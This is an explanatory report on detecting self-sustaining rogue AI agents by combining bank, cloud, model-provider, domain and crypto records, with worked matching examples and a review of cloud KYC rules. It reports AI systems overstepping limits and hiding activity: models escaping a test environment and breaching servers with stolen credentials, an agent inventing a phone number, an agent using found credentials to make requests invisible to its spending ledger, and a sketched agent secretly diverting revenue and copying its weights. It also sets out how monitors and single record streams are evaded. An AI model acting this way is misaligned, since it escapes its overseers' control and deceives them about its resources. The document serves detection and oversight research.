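# Combining payment records with compute, cloud and domain purchases to detect rogue AI operations

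## What an AI running without human control would need to buy, and who records it

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks in many steps: it writes and runs code, sends messages, fills in forms and, increasingly, pays for things. The model runs on processors, mostly GPUs, and someone has to pay for the processing power, or *compute*. For nearly every agent now in use, the payer is an identifiable customer of an identifiable company. Researchers who study loss of control over AI worry about an agent that no longer has such a customer behind it. That agent would still need machines to run on and a way to pay for them, and banks, cloud companies and other sellers would record its purchases.

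A *record stream* is one kind of record from one kind of holder, such as card payments at banks or customer accounts at cloud companies. *Data fusion* means joining streams from different holders so that an analyst can read the entries about one actor together. It depends on *join keys*, which are details that appear in two streams and link them, such as a card number, email address, IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or crypto wallet address. *Bulk joining* means combining everyone's records in advance and searching them for suspicious patterns. In a *query on suspicion*, an investigator who already suspects one account asks several record holders about it. A *false positive* is a lawful customer whom either method wrongly flags.

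### What counts as a rogue AI operation

A *rogue AI operation* is an AI system that keeps itself running and acquires resources outside the control of any responsible person or organisation. This excludes an agent directed by a criminal, because a person controls it, even though both might buy exactly the same things. The definition also doesn't depend on intentions, because whether anyone controls a system and who pays its bills are questions of fact that can be answered without a theory of what the system wants. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, which seems fair as a complaint about headlines but not about this definition.

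*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based on published literature and 14 expert interviews, describes two ways of losing control of an AI agent. An agent might escape the environment it started in and gather resources by itself, or an institution might deploy an agent lawfully and gradually lose control of its decisions. Purchase records are mainly useful for detecting the escaped agent, which has to find its own machines. The institution already pays for what its agent needs, so nothing unusual appears in anyone's records until the agent starts acquiring resources outside the institution.

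Nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue operation by early December 2026, though there had been near cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models were apparently seeking information they needed for a task OpenAI had set them. This was a serious containment failure, but well short of an AI system supporting itself. Techdirt counted three major escapes of this kind by September.

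The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. Bollinger and colleagues judge that in mid-2026 monitors were watching "almost nothing" of the traces they could in theory detect. The largest systematic count they cite, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour in more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts. It covers deception and rule-breaking in conversations and logs, and does not measure whether any system was paying its own costs.

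Some people are deliberately trying to build something close to an AI that runs without human control. Conway, an open-source project by the developer Sigil Wen, gives an agent a crypto wallet. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the agent can then rent compute, buy domains and pay for its own *inference* (running a trained model) without a person approving each step, and its goal is to earn enough to cover its costs. "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," Wen writes on the project's page. A running copy's purchases would look the same whether or not it counted as rogue, which depends on whether the person who launched it can still stop it and answers for what it does.

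### What it would have to buy

The most detailed estimate comes from Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Their subject is an agent that could run a hacking campaign for weeks or months with no human help, which is a demanding case. For a first set-up they list:

- tens to hundreds of H100s, an Nvidia GPU for data centres, or the equivalent in other chips
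- software that passes the model's answers to the agents using it
- tens to hundreds of virtual machines (rented shares of a server), assuming one for each agent that does a person's work
- a network of proxies, or the anonymising network Tor, to hide where the traffic comes from

The operation would then have to pay rent, or pay for electricity and cooling if it owns its hardware, as well as for domain registrations and upkeep of the proxies. The GPU range is wide partly because nobody knows how large a model the job would need. Ee and colleagues assume a model with between 1 and 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They think a cybercrime syndicate could more plausibly start such an operation if the minimum were nearer 50 to 200 H100s.

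Running a single copy of a frontier model takes less. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that one copy needs 8 to 16 GPUs in a standard configuration, and 72 or more for mixture of experts designs, which spread a model over many specialised parts. This is one practitioner's estimate, but it is compatible with the IAPS range if the larger IAPS figure covers a whole team of agents working at once, as seems likely.

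Rental prices change, but at about $2.50 an hour, one H100 chip would cost $60 a day and eight would cost $480. A hundred would cost $6,000 a day, or about $180,000 a month, which would require steady income or a large theft.

An agent that only rents access to someone else's model spends far less. It buys *API credits*, prepaid or metered use of a model that runs on its provider's computers, and can itself run on an ordinary laptop. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million output tokens (fragments of text) a day, costing around $75. That is $15 per million tokens, or $2,250 over thirty days. Providers also charge for input tokens, which this figure excludes, so a real bill on the same model would be higher.

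A cheaper model greatly reduces this cost. Build or Die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, from a company that hosts self-funding agents, estimates that a lightly active agent on a small Claude model costs $3 to $15 a month and a heavily active one on Claude Opus or GPT-5 costs $200 to $2,000. These are a vendor's figures, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but even the highest works out at less than $75 a day. Ee and colleagues cite research by Epoch AI in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls two- to threefold a year. If prices follow, the same work will cost a third to a half as much by mid-2027. Agents can also cut their own costs. In a test that Bollinger and colleagues describe, an agent building and publishing an iPhone app reorganised its workflow partway through and cut its running costs tenfold, without being prompted by the researchers.

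The two studies disagree about which of these bills to expect. Ee and colleagues consider rented model access a single point of failure because the provider can cut it off, so they expect a mixture of self-hosted models and opportunistic API use. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed mostly expected the agent's software to run on a local machine and its reasoning to happen at a large provider. Despite the risk of being cut off, a first rogue operation seems to me more likely to rent model access, because renting costs less and the agent does not need a copy of its own *weights*, the files that hold the model.

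To host itself, an agent needs the model's weights. It might run on an open-weight model that anyone can download, its operator might have given it access, or it might break into the system that stores them. The files are large (about 800 gigabytes for the open model Llama 3.1-405B), so copying them to a new server shows up in storage and data-transfer charges. Ee and colleagues sketch how an agent working for an operator could come to host itself. It first diverts a little of the revenue it earns to a private wallet and saves up. It then buys API credits or cloud time, so the first unusual purchases happen before it copies its weights to servers that the operator does not know about.

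Buying chips would make an operation harder to shut down, but it requires capital, premises and people to install the hardware. Long-term cloud contracts usually require a vetted company, a credit check and export-control clearance. Buying a single gaming GPU avoids most of these requirements. Ee and colleagues report that such a card can run models about as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, but a software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that local models on hardware under $5,000 are "really not that smart". Both could be right, since the first claim is probably based on benchmark scores and the second on daily use. If small models become good enough for long tasks, an operation might need to buy only one graphics card and an internet connection. An operation that steals its compute would not appear in purchase records.

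### How software pays

Ordinary payment systems are designed for a person to start and approve each purchase. Several newer ones let a person delegate that step. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, lists four emerging standards. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user buy from a merchant inside a chat. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines, and x402 builds payment into a web request.

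x402 matters most here because it can work without a bank. It uses *stablecoins*, crypto tokens pegged to a currency, and takes its name from "402", the web's status code for "payment required". Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments, set out the steps. The agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price, a type of token and a wallet address. The agent signs a transfer and repeats its request with the payment or a proof of it attached. Often an intermediary called a facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and may cover the network fee. The server checks the payment and delivers.

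The agent needs only a funded wallet. A wallet at an exchange requires *know-your-customer checks* (KYC), in which the company verifies the customer's identity, but software can generate a self-hosted wallet without any check. Some compute sellers accept payment from self-hosted wallets. Ee and colleagues point to Hyperbolic, a GPU cloud that takes x402 payments and advertises hundreds of H100s. That many GPUs is enough for the smaller set-ups above, but a set-up at the top of the IAPS range could use most of Hyperbolic's stock.

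*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase incubated. The running total of payments rose from roughly 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

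Much of this traffic may have little to do with agents. Hodge found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements across three blockchains, an average of 26 cents, and concluded that most of the volume was not agentic. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that an interested party can manufacture settlements, so the count cannot measure adoption. Investigators would therefore have to search through many tiny payments with no reliable label showing which ones came from an agent. An hourly payment of $250 for a hundred H100s would stand out among them, but the operation could also split the rent into smaller payments.

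Card networks have built their own payment systems for agents. Mastercard Agent Pay gives an agent a token that stands in for the card number, with limits that the cardholder sets. Each purchase still needs its own card authorisation, which Zhang and colleagues consider a poor fit for frequent small payments. Visa has written a card specification for MPP and, according to the data company Dune, released a tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line. With both networks, each purchase is still tied to a bank and an account holder.

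An agent can also now open a cloud account, buy a domain and pay in a single process. Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting, network services and domains, announced this in April 2026 with the payment company Stripe. A user signs in to Stripe and gives the agent a task, and the agent picks the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe confirms the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account if that email address has none. Stripe then sends Cloudflare a payment token to bill against, and the agent receives credentials to put its software online.

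A person still signs in, accepts Cloudflare's terms and links a payment method. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. At the prices above, that buys 40 hours on one H100, or less than a day and a half of the very active agent's output. To sustain itself through this service, a rogue operation would need someone's account and a higher spending limit on it.

### What each record holder can see

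The table sets out the main streams. Exact fields vary between companies and countries.

| Record stream | Who holds it | What it shows | What it hides | Join keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and bank payments | Banks, card networks, payment processors | Payer, payee, amount, time | The item and its use; the final seller, if a reseller takes the payment | Card or account number, name, billing address; often email and IP address at the processor |
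| Cloud and GPU rental | Cloud companies, GPU marketplaces | Machine types, hours, data volumes, logins | Purpose of the work; activity on other clouds | Email, phone number, payment token, IP addresses of logins and rented machines |
| Model access | Model providers | Model, token counts, timing; prompts and answers where logs exist | What the agent does elsewhere; content, where a business customer has disabled logging | Email, payment token, IP address of the calling machine |
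| Domain registration | Registrars; partly public | Domain name, dates, name servers | The registrant, if a privacy service stands in; the purpose | Domain name, registrant email, payment token |
| Network services | Proxy, hosting and internet companies | Connecting addresses, volume, timing | Encrypted content; the user behind a shared address | IP address, domain name, account email |
| Stablecoin transfers | Public ledger | Wallets, amounts, times | The owner and usually the item | Wallet address, transaction number |
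| Crypto exchange accounts | Exchanges, custodial wallet companies | Verified identity, deposits, withdrawals | Spending after money moves to a self-hosted wallet and onward | Name, bank account, wallet address |
| Agent purchasing platforms | Stripe and similar companies | Signed-in user, providers chosen, charges | What the agent does with the services | Email, platform identity, payment token |
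| Hardware sales | Retailers, resellers | Chip model, quantity, delivery address | Final location and use | Card number, delivery address, serial number |

Card records include the payee's name, so a single bank can already see that one customer pays a cloud company, a domain registrar and a model provider. The amounts help a little, since $12 to a registrar is probably one domain and $180,000 a month to a GPU cloud is a lot of compute. But the bank normally cannot tell whether a cloud payment bought GPUs or file storage, or whether the machines ran a shop's website or a copy of a model. The cloud company can answer the first question and part of the second. Combining the records would therefore mostly reveal what the customer bought rather than which companies it paid, at least while the operation uses only one bank.

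Banks also report suspicious transactions to a national *financial intelligence unit*, which in the United States is FinCEN, through confidential filings called *suspicious activity reports*. It is much less clear what should make a bank suspicious of an AI agent. Bollinger and colleagues say that the literature on agents' financial capabilities is limited, and list agents' financial traces as an area that needs dedicated research.

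Some of the identifiers that could link these records are more reliable than others. An email address links accounts only if the operation reuses it, and new addresses are free. Phone numbers may be false. In the iPhone app test, the agent invented one instead of asking its operators, and nobody noticed until they read the logs afterwards. Cloud companies reassign IP addresses between customers, so matching them requires accurate times in both records. Payment tokens hide the card number from the seller, and two sellers may hold different tokens for the same card, so the processor or the card network would have to connect them. Stripe is unusually well placed to link purchases made through its own platform, because it holds both the user's identity and the list of providers.

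Anyone can create any number of wallet addresses for free, but the money in them has to come from somewhere. Around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days. When deposits to several wallets come from one source, the public ledger links those wallets, and if the source is an exchange, the exchange has a verified name for the customer. Fewer records exist when sellers don't require accounts. Dune, for example, sells data queries to agents through MPP at five cents a credit without requiring a Dune account. MPP also lets an agent approve a spending limit once and then pay in a stream without a ledger entry for each call. Such a purchase leaves no customer email or phone number to match, only the payment details and any IP address the seller's server logged.

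## The case for combining the records

Supporters of combining records argue that each of a rogue operation's purchases would look ordinary to the company that made the sale, and that only someone who could see the purchases together would find them odd. There is no confirmed rogue operation to test this on, so the case rests mostly on expert judgement and arithmetic, with some support from experiments on related problems.

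### Why one observer may not be enough

Bollinger and colleagues make the case most fully. Their study, published in June 2026, took a small team twelve weeks. The team interviewed 14 people, all anonymous, from fields such as AI security, cyber defence, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation. It used a template that cyber analysts apply to hacking groups to profile two threats, the escaped agent and the institution's own agent. The template covers the adversary and its capabilities, infrastructure and victims.

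Bollinger and colleagues hypothesise that identifying a rogue AI requires simultaneously monitoring what it produces, what it spends on infrastructure and the setting in which it runs. An agent might make its output look normal, but it still needs physical machines. They found no institution that combines network monitoring, financial intelligence and open sources for this purpose. The companies that hold the most useful data are also not the organisations that watch for AI risks.

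They list 12 observable traces and rate each for how feasible it is to detect and how much an analyst could learn from it, but they did not test the hypothesis. The best support for opening company records is their rating of one trace, an AI system making unexpected outside connections or copying itself across servers. They rate this trace as highly informative but consider detection feasible mainly for someone with regulatory access to company data.

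None of the 12 traces covers card payments, cloud bills or crypto transfers. Procurement records appear, but as a sign that an institution's own agent is drifting. Elsewhere the study calls billing anomalies, compute purchases and crypto flows a "complementary layer" for finding an escaped agent, but doesn't rate them. The existing ratings also draw on few interviews, with four informing the infrastructure chapter and three the behaviour chapter. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, thought traffic to model providers was the most reliable single lead.

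An invented scenario about an escaped agent shows why payment records might still matter. The agent uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud, then pays for more compute from crypto accounts funded by bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. The bounty platform would see a productive security researcher, the public ledger would show money arriving and leaving, and the cloud company would see a customer who pays on time.

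In a May report from IAPS, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from studying cyberattacks. They describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could see the wider campaign because the attackers relied on its service. Other attackers have since spread their work across AI services, and one campaign against the Mexican government combined Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

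Spreading requests over several models also helps attackers get past safeguards. In an experiment cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, researchers split the writing of malicious code between two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus. They succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. A provider that receives only one part of the job may be unable to tell what the whole is for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that the evidence lies in how scattered events relate to one another, and they propose an industry exchange to pool it.

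The paper is about hacking, often with a person in charge, and it proposes pooling security alerts rather than purchase records. The reasoning seems to carry over, since an operation could split its server rentals between four cloud companies much as it splits its prompts between models. But each extra account requires another sign-up and another payment, and each time the operation might reuse a card, wallet or address that links the accounts.

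### Two ways in which joining helps

Several weak signs together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. A customer who rents GPUs, registers thirty domains or pays from a new crypto wallet is almost certainly lawful, but far fewer customers do all three in the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies similar reasoning to a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and counts three or more of them in a single case among the signs of level 4. Each of those indicators is worrying by itself, whereas renting a GPU isn't, so any suspicion based on purchase records would have to rely on much weaker signs.

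Combining records can also expose a contradiction that neither record contains alone. A customer might plausibly tell its bank that it is a florist, or tell a cloud company that it needs a hundred H100s, but a florist is unlikely to need them. The combined records might also show that one wallet pays for accounts under forty different names, or that the only logins to an account come from a server that a supposedly unrelated customer rents. An AI system managing its own machines could easily leave that login pattern, because it has no office or home connection to log in from.

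People have already done something close to the wallet example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that companies harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models bought access through resellers, whose networks of fraudulent accounts spread the traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026). *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post by the identity-checking company Didit, quotes Anthropic as having noticed "identical patterns, shared payment methods, and coordinated timing" across accounts.

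That is good evidence that payment details can link supposedly unrelated accounts. It is weaker evidence for joining records across companies, since Anthropic could compare payment methods on its own accounts without data from anyone else. Joining records across companies would help most if the network had opened only a few accounts with each of many providers.

Testing for contradictions also lets an analyst say beforehand what ought not to happen. That makes it closer to hand-written descriptions of known threats than to automatic detection of abnormal computer behaviour. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that the hand-written descriptions had worked better, and that years of attempts at automatic detection had "never really succeeded". A contradiction test still needs exceptions, because a parent company may pay for its subsidiaries, a reseller for its clients and a university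 for its laboratories, and each would put many names behind one payment method.

### How record matching works

Both kinds of evidence depend on knowing that two records concern the same actor. Matching software usually works this out in five steps:

1. It puts the details into a common form, with email addresses in lower case, phone numbers in one format and times in one time zone.
2. It narrows the field. Comparing every account in one file of 10 million with every account in another would take 100 trillion comparisons, so the software compares only pairs that already share something, such as a postcode or a payment date.
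3. It scores each remaining pair by how many details agree and how rarely they would agree by chance.
4. It links pairs above one threshold, discards those below another and leaves the middle to a person.
5. It groups the links. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three become one actor.

The scoring step follows a theory that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Let *m* be the probability that a detail agrees when two records belong to the same actor, and *u* the probability that it agrees when they don't. An agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by *m*/*u*.

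In an example with invented values, the last four digits of a card agree in 90% of true pairs and, by chance, in 1 of 10,000 false pairs, so agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 9,000. An IP address agrees in 50% of true pairs and 1 of 100,000 false pairs, so agreement multiplies the odds by 50,000. If an account has one true partner among 10 million candidates, the starting odds are roughly 1 to 10 million. Agreement on the card digits alone raises them to about 1 to 1,100, agreement on the IP address alone raises them to 1 to 200, and agreement on both raises them to 45 to 1 in favour of a match.

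This multiplication assumes that chance matches on the two details are independent. But customers of one reseller may share both its server address and its card, and the software would then merge the records of strangers with high confidence. The fifth step makes such false matches worse, because a single shared proxy address can link thousands of people into one apparent actor. False matches also create false contradictions. If the software attributes a reseller's wallet to a customer, it will report one customer with hundreds of names.

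The opposite error is a missed match, which makes one actor's purchases look like those of several customers. A rogue operation could easily cause missed matches by using a new email address and a new wallet for each purchase.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an organization has joined the records into 10 million customer accounts, of which 10 belong to rogue operations. It applies four flags, one each for steady GPU rental, heavy use of a model provider, batches of new domains and proxy services. Each flag marks 60% of rogue accounts and 2% of lawful ones.

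A single flag finds 6 of the 10 rogue accounts, along with 200,000 lawful ones. If the flags are independent, so that one firing makes another no more or less likely, their rates multiply. Requiring all four then catches 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%, of the rogue accounts, an average of 1.3. It also flags 16 in 100 million lawful accounts, an average of 1.6 false hits. An investigator would have about three accounts to examine, and nearly half of such hits would be real. Requiring all four flags would miss almost nine of the ten rogue accounts, but no single record stream could produce a list that short.

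Lawful purchases are not independent, though. If 20,000 of the lawful customers are AI companies that routinely buy all four things, they will trigger every flag, and the 1.3 true hits will come with 20,002 false ones. Testing the flags one at a time would barely reveal the problem, because each flag's false positive rate would rise only from 2% to 2.2%.

A contradiction test, such as whether one wallet pays for accounts under many names, can shorten the list. If 1% of the AI companies fail it, perhaps because a reseller pays their bills, and 70% of the rogue accounts fail it, the list shrinks to 200 AI companies and 0.9 rogue accounts. Each name on the list is then about 70 times as likely to be rogue as before, a larger gain than adding a third and fourth flag could achieve once the AI companies are in the population.

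Once the contradiction test is in place, requiring all four flags is a mistake. Nearly all the remaining false hits are AI companies, which trigger every flag, so adding flags doesn't remove them, but each extra flag loses 40% of the rogue accounts. If ordinary customers also fail the contradiction test 1% of the time, requiring only two chosen flags and a contradiction would find 2.5 rogue accounts along with 240 false hits.

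The result changes again when the software fails to match some purchases to the right account. Suppose it correctly matches each of a rogue operation's purchases 80% of the time, and each of a lawful customer's 95% of the time, because lawful customers have no reason to vary their cards and email addresses. A rule that requires four purchases would then find only 41% of the rogue accounts it would have found with perfect matching, but 81% of the lawful ones.

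| Rule | Rogue accounts found, of 10 | Lawful accounts flagged | Accounts to check per rogue one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag, before adding AI companies | 6.0 | 200,000 | 33,000 |
| Four flags, before adding AI companies | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Four flags, with AI companies | 1.3 | 20,002 | 15,000 |
| Four flags and a contradiction | 0.9 | 200 | 220 |
| Two flags and a contradiction | 2.5 | 240 | 96 |
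| Four flags and a contradiction, with lost matches | 0.4 | 163 | 440 |
| Two flags and a contradiction, with lost matches | 1.6 | 217 | 135 |

If the operation takes more care and the software matches only half of its purchases, the four-flag rule finds 0.06 rogue accounts, effectively none, while the two-flag rule still finds 0.6. If false matches triple the share of AI companies that fail the contradiction test, the number of false hits rises from 200 to 600.

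Some of these assumptions may be too harsh. An operation that needs all four things will buy all four, so the flags may coincide for rogue accounts as well. In the extreme case, the same six accounts would trip every flag and, if no matches were lost, 4.2 of them would remain after the contradiction test. Rent is also paid repeatedly, so the screening can be repeated. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because each new attempt gives the defender another chance. If a monthly screen caught 9% of rogue accounts and the months were independent, it would catch 68% within a year. In practice the months would probably not be independent, because an operation that escaped one screen by keeping its wallets separate would be likely to escape the next in the same way.

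The same contradiction test works much better on accounts already under suspicion than in a bulk search. Suppose a cloud company's staff have picked out 100 worrying accounts, of which one is rogue and 99 belong to AI companies. Asking other record holders about those 100 and applying the test would leave, on average, 0.7 rogue accounts and one lawful one. The bulk search is difficult mostly because rogue accounts are so rare, and they are much less rare among accounts that staff already suspect.

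### Evidence from neighbouring problems

An experiment published in October 2026 provides a small, real example of spending that did not appear in one ledger. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which AI agents try to improve other models. Each agent uses a single key to access five services, including model training and evaluation, and a shared ledger deducts the cost of its usage from a budget, usually $500.

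In one run the agent, Claude Opus 5, listed the settings of the container it was working in and found credentials for its own model, which the researchers paid for separately. It wrote scripts that checked its balance before and after each request, then used the credentials to send requests to about 14 models. The balance did not change, so anyone watching only the ledger would have concluded that the agent was doing nothing.

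The researchers used a second AI agent to monitor the run. It read the first agent's *trajectory*, the running record of its steps, and its activity and spending on every service. The monitor reported the probes, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06 at list prices.

The unchanged balance illustrates what one record stream can miss. It is less clear whether the monitor needed all the others. The scripts were part of the trajectory, so the trajectory alone might have been enough, but Meng and colleagues did not test it alone. Monitoring was also easier in their setup than it would be for any bank or cloud company. One organisation held the records, one key identified the agent throughout, and the monitor could read the agent's working notes, which sellers of domains or GPU time normally cannot see.

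Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, come nearer to measuring what combined evidence adds. Their September 2026 benchmark, built at the company Gordon AI, tests whether software can detect fraud involving agents that spend money. It separates the evidence into five levels:

- the agent's stated reasoning
- the payment request, with its amount and payee
- the settlement, meaning whether the money moved
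- the seller's prices and history
- the person or firm for whom the agent is acting

They note that no single party observes all five. The benchmark covers twenty kinds of fraud in simulated traffic, with settings taken from 1,068 real settlements. It scores detectors only at the first two levels.

The most relevant kind of fraud is a mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it pays for. Detecting it should require both the agent's reasoning, which contains the claim, and the payment that contradicts it. The reasoning detector caught 52% of cases, the payment detectors caught 13%, and all the detectors together caught 59%.

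The rise from 52% to 59% is not evidence that reading the levels side by side helped, because two unrelated detectors with the same individual scores would catch 58% between them if an alarm from either were enough. With only 46 test cases, the difference could also be chance. Srivastava and Paul leave detection across levels to future work and say that no deployed system unifies the levels.

In their figures, seven detectors that each flag 10% of honest traffic would together send 47% of it to a reviewer if any one alarm were enough to trigger a review. They instead set one threshold for the combined score, which cut the flag rate on honest traffic to 6.5%. At that threshold, they detected eight of the twenty kinds of fraud no better than chance. Most of the benchmark concerns sellers who overcharge and agents that break spending rules, rather than agents with no owner, so the percentages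 themselves are weak evidence about rogue operations.

The benchmark is more informative about join keys. In the real payment data, every settlement carried an identifier for the agent, but only 0.47% carried one for the session, which would group the payments of one task. Srivastava and Paul scored their detectors on simulated traffic, once with each agent's history carried over between sessions and once with it wiped. The results agreed to three decimal places, so linking an agent's sessions did not improve detection, at least in that traffic.

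Srivastava and Paul nevertheless give an economic reason to gather evidence by agent rather than by payment. The median payment in their data was $0.007. If a human review costs $1, as they assume, checking a payment of that size costs about 143 times its value. A reviewer can therefore only afford to look at an agent after many small signs have built up against it. Srivastava and Paul leave open how many signs that would take.

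## The case for watching a single point

Joining records from many companies exposes large numbers of lawful customers to a search, which is hard to justify if one company could see enough on its own to detect a rogue AI operation. Companies that run the most capable models for paying users might see enough, and so might companies that rent out computing hardware.

### Model providers as a chokepoint

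Bollinger and colleagues reason that only a small number of companies worldwide can serve frontier models, because the models need so many GPUs. An agent that depends on a frontier model has to send a request to one of these providers for every step of its reasoning. It can change its email address, wallet and hosting company, but it still has to send those requests. The cybersecurity director they interviewed called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

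Two trends should push more activity through these companies. Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, so a capable agent uses more inference than it once did. The study cites industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of AI compute by 2026, up from a third in 2023. Consumer hardware is also getting more expensive, which makes it harder to run a good model at home. One interviewee said memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

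An internet company that carries this traffic sees a *DNS lookup*, the request that turns a domain name into an IP address, and then an encrypted connection. From these, it can tell that some machine is using a model, how often and at what hours. The model provider also has the customer's account and usually the prompts and answers.

Bollinger and colleagues focus mainly on the internet company's view, which they rate as medium in feasibility and high in value. They think analysts could monitor it with existing open-source methods and no privileged access. That seems optimistic, because connection records belong to the networks that carry the traffic, and the DNS data that analysts can buy usually doesn't identify the machine behind a lookup.

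There is also so much ordinary developer traffic to frontier models that, even by the study's account, volume alone is no longer a reliable sign, and anomalies appear only at an unusual scale or time. A rogue agent might never reach an unusual scale. The very active agent in the study's cost estimate produces 5 million output tokens a day, an average of 58 a second, which is roughly the speed at which a frontier model writes a single answer. Round-the-clock use might distinguish it from a person, but plenty of lawful software runs all night, and the study rates continuous activity as a low-value trace.

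The provider has a better view because its staff can look at what the agent is doing. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended watching agents for the same bad behaviour that security teams look for in human attackers. This would work for an agent that breaks into servers, but less well for one that trades crypto to pay for next month's inference, because the prompts could be identical whether its owner checks on it every day or has abandoned it.

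The argument also holds only for agents that need a frontier model. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has no provider and pays no usage bill, and Bollinger and colleagues think it leaves almost no traces visible from outside. People download such models in large numbers, including versions modified to weaken their safeguards. One analysis they cite counted 8,608 repositories of modified models on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

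No model provider would see an agent that used one of these. But unless the agent had enough GPUs of its own, it would have to rent some, and a cloud company could then notice.

### Checking who rents the machines

Cloud companies may not know much about their customers. When the US Department of Commerce asked for comments in 2021, respondents said that providers collected no uniform set of details before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security reported these comments in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

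In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying banking's know-your-customer rules to cloud companies. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government make these companies verify customers who rent more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim were mostly concerned with developers training frontier models, and with foreign firms that could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They also pointed out that a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can't easily recall a chip that someone has bought.

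The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024, aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rent American servers, commit a crime and quickly move to other servers. They often rent through foreign resellers that may not track who their customers are. The rule would cover any American company that sells processing, storage, networking or similar resources on which customers can run software of their choice, and would apply to free trials too.

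*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's client note by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, calls that definition "expansive" because it includes content delivery networks (servers that hold copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and domain name resolution. A rogue operation that rented proxies to hide its traffic would therefore face the same identity check as one renting GPUs. Resolving a domain name is a different service from registering one, however. Many respondents in 2021 had asked Commerce to help investigators get domain registrars' records, which had become harder to obtain after the European Union's data protection law took effect.

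AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the rule's text. A provider would first have to establish whether a customer was a US person, and whether the same was true of everyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. If so, the rule would require nothing further. From any foreign customer the provider would have to collect:

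- a name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means of payment, such as a card number or crypto wallet address
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider would then verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or other methods. It would need procedures for deciding when to refuse a customer it could not verify, and when to restrict or close the account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce could exempt providers that had good enough programmes for deterring abuse.

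These details include nearly all the join keys that connect cloud accounts to other record streams. The rule would make joining records much easier, though supporters of a single observer could say it would also let a cloud company spot a suspicious customer on its own. One of the rule's stated purposes is to help law enforcement request records, which is a query made on suspicion. The records would stay with the provider, although the rule would let providers share threat information with one another.

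Such a check would hinder a rogue operation. The rule defines a customer as an individual or an entity, and software is neither, so an agent would need a false identity, a company or a willing person. Posing as an American would probably be the easiest way to avoid the check, since the provider would need only a sound basis for believing that the customer was American. Some respondents thought that capable attackers would evade identity checks anyway. Even so, an operation using a false identity would first have to obtain it, and the same identity might turn up again on another account.

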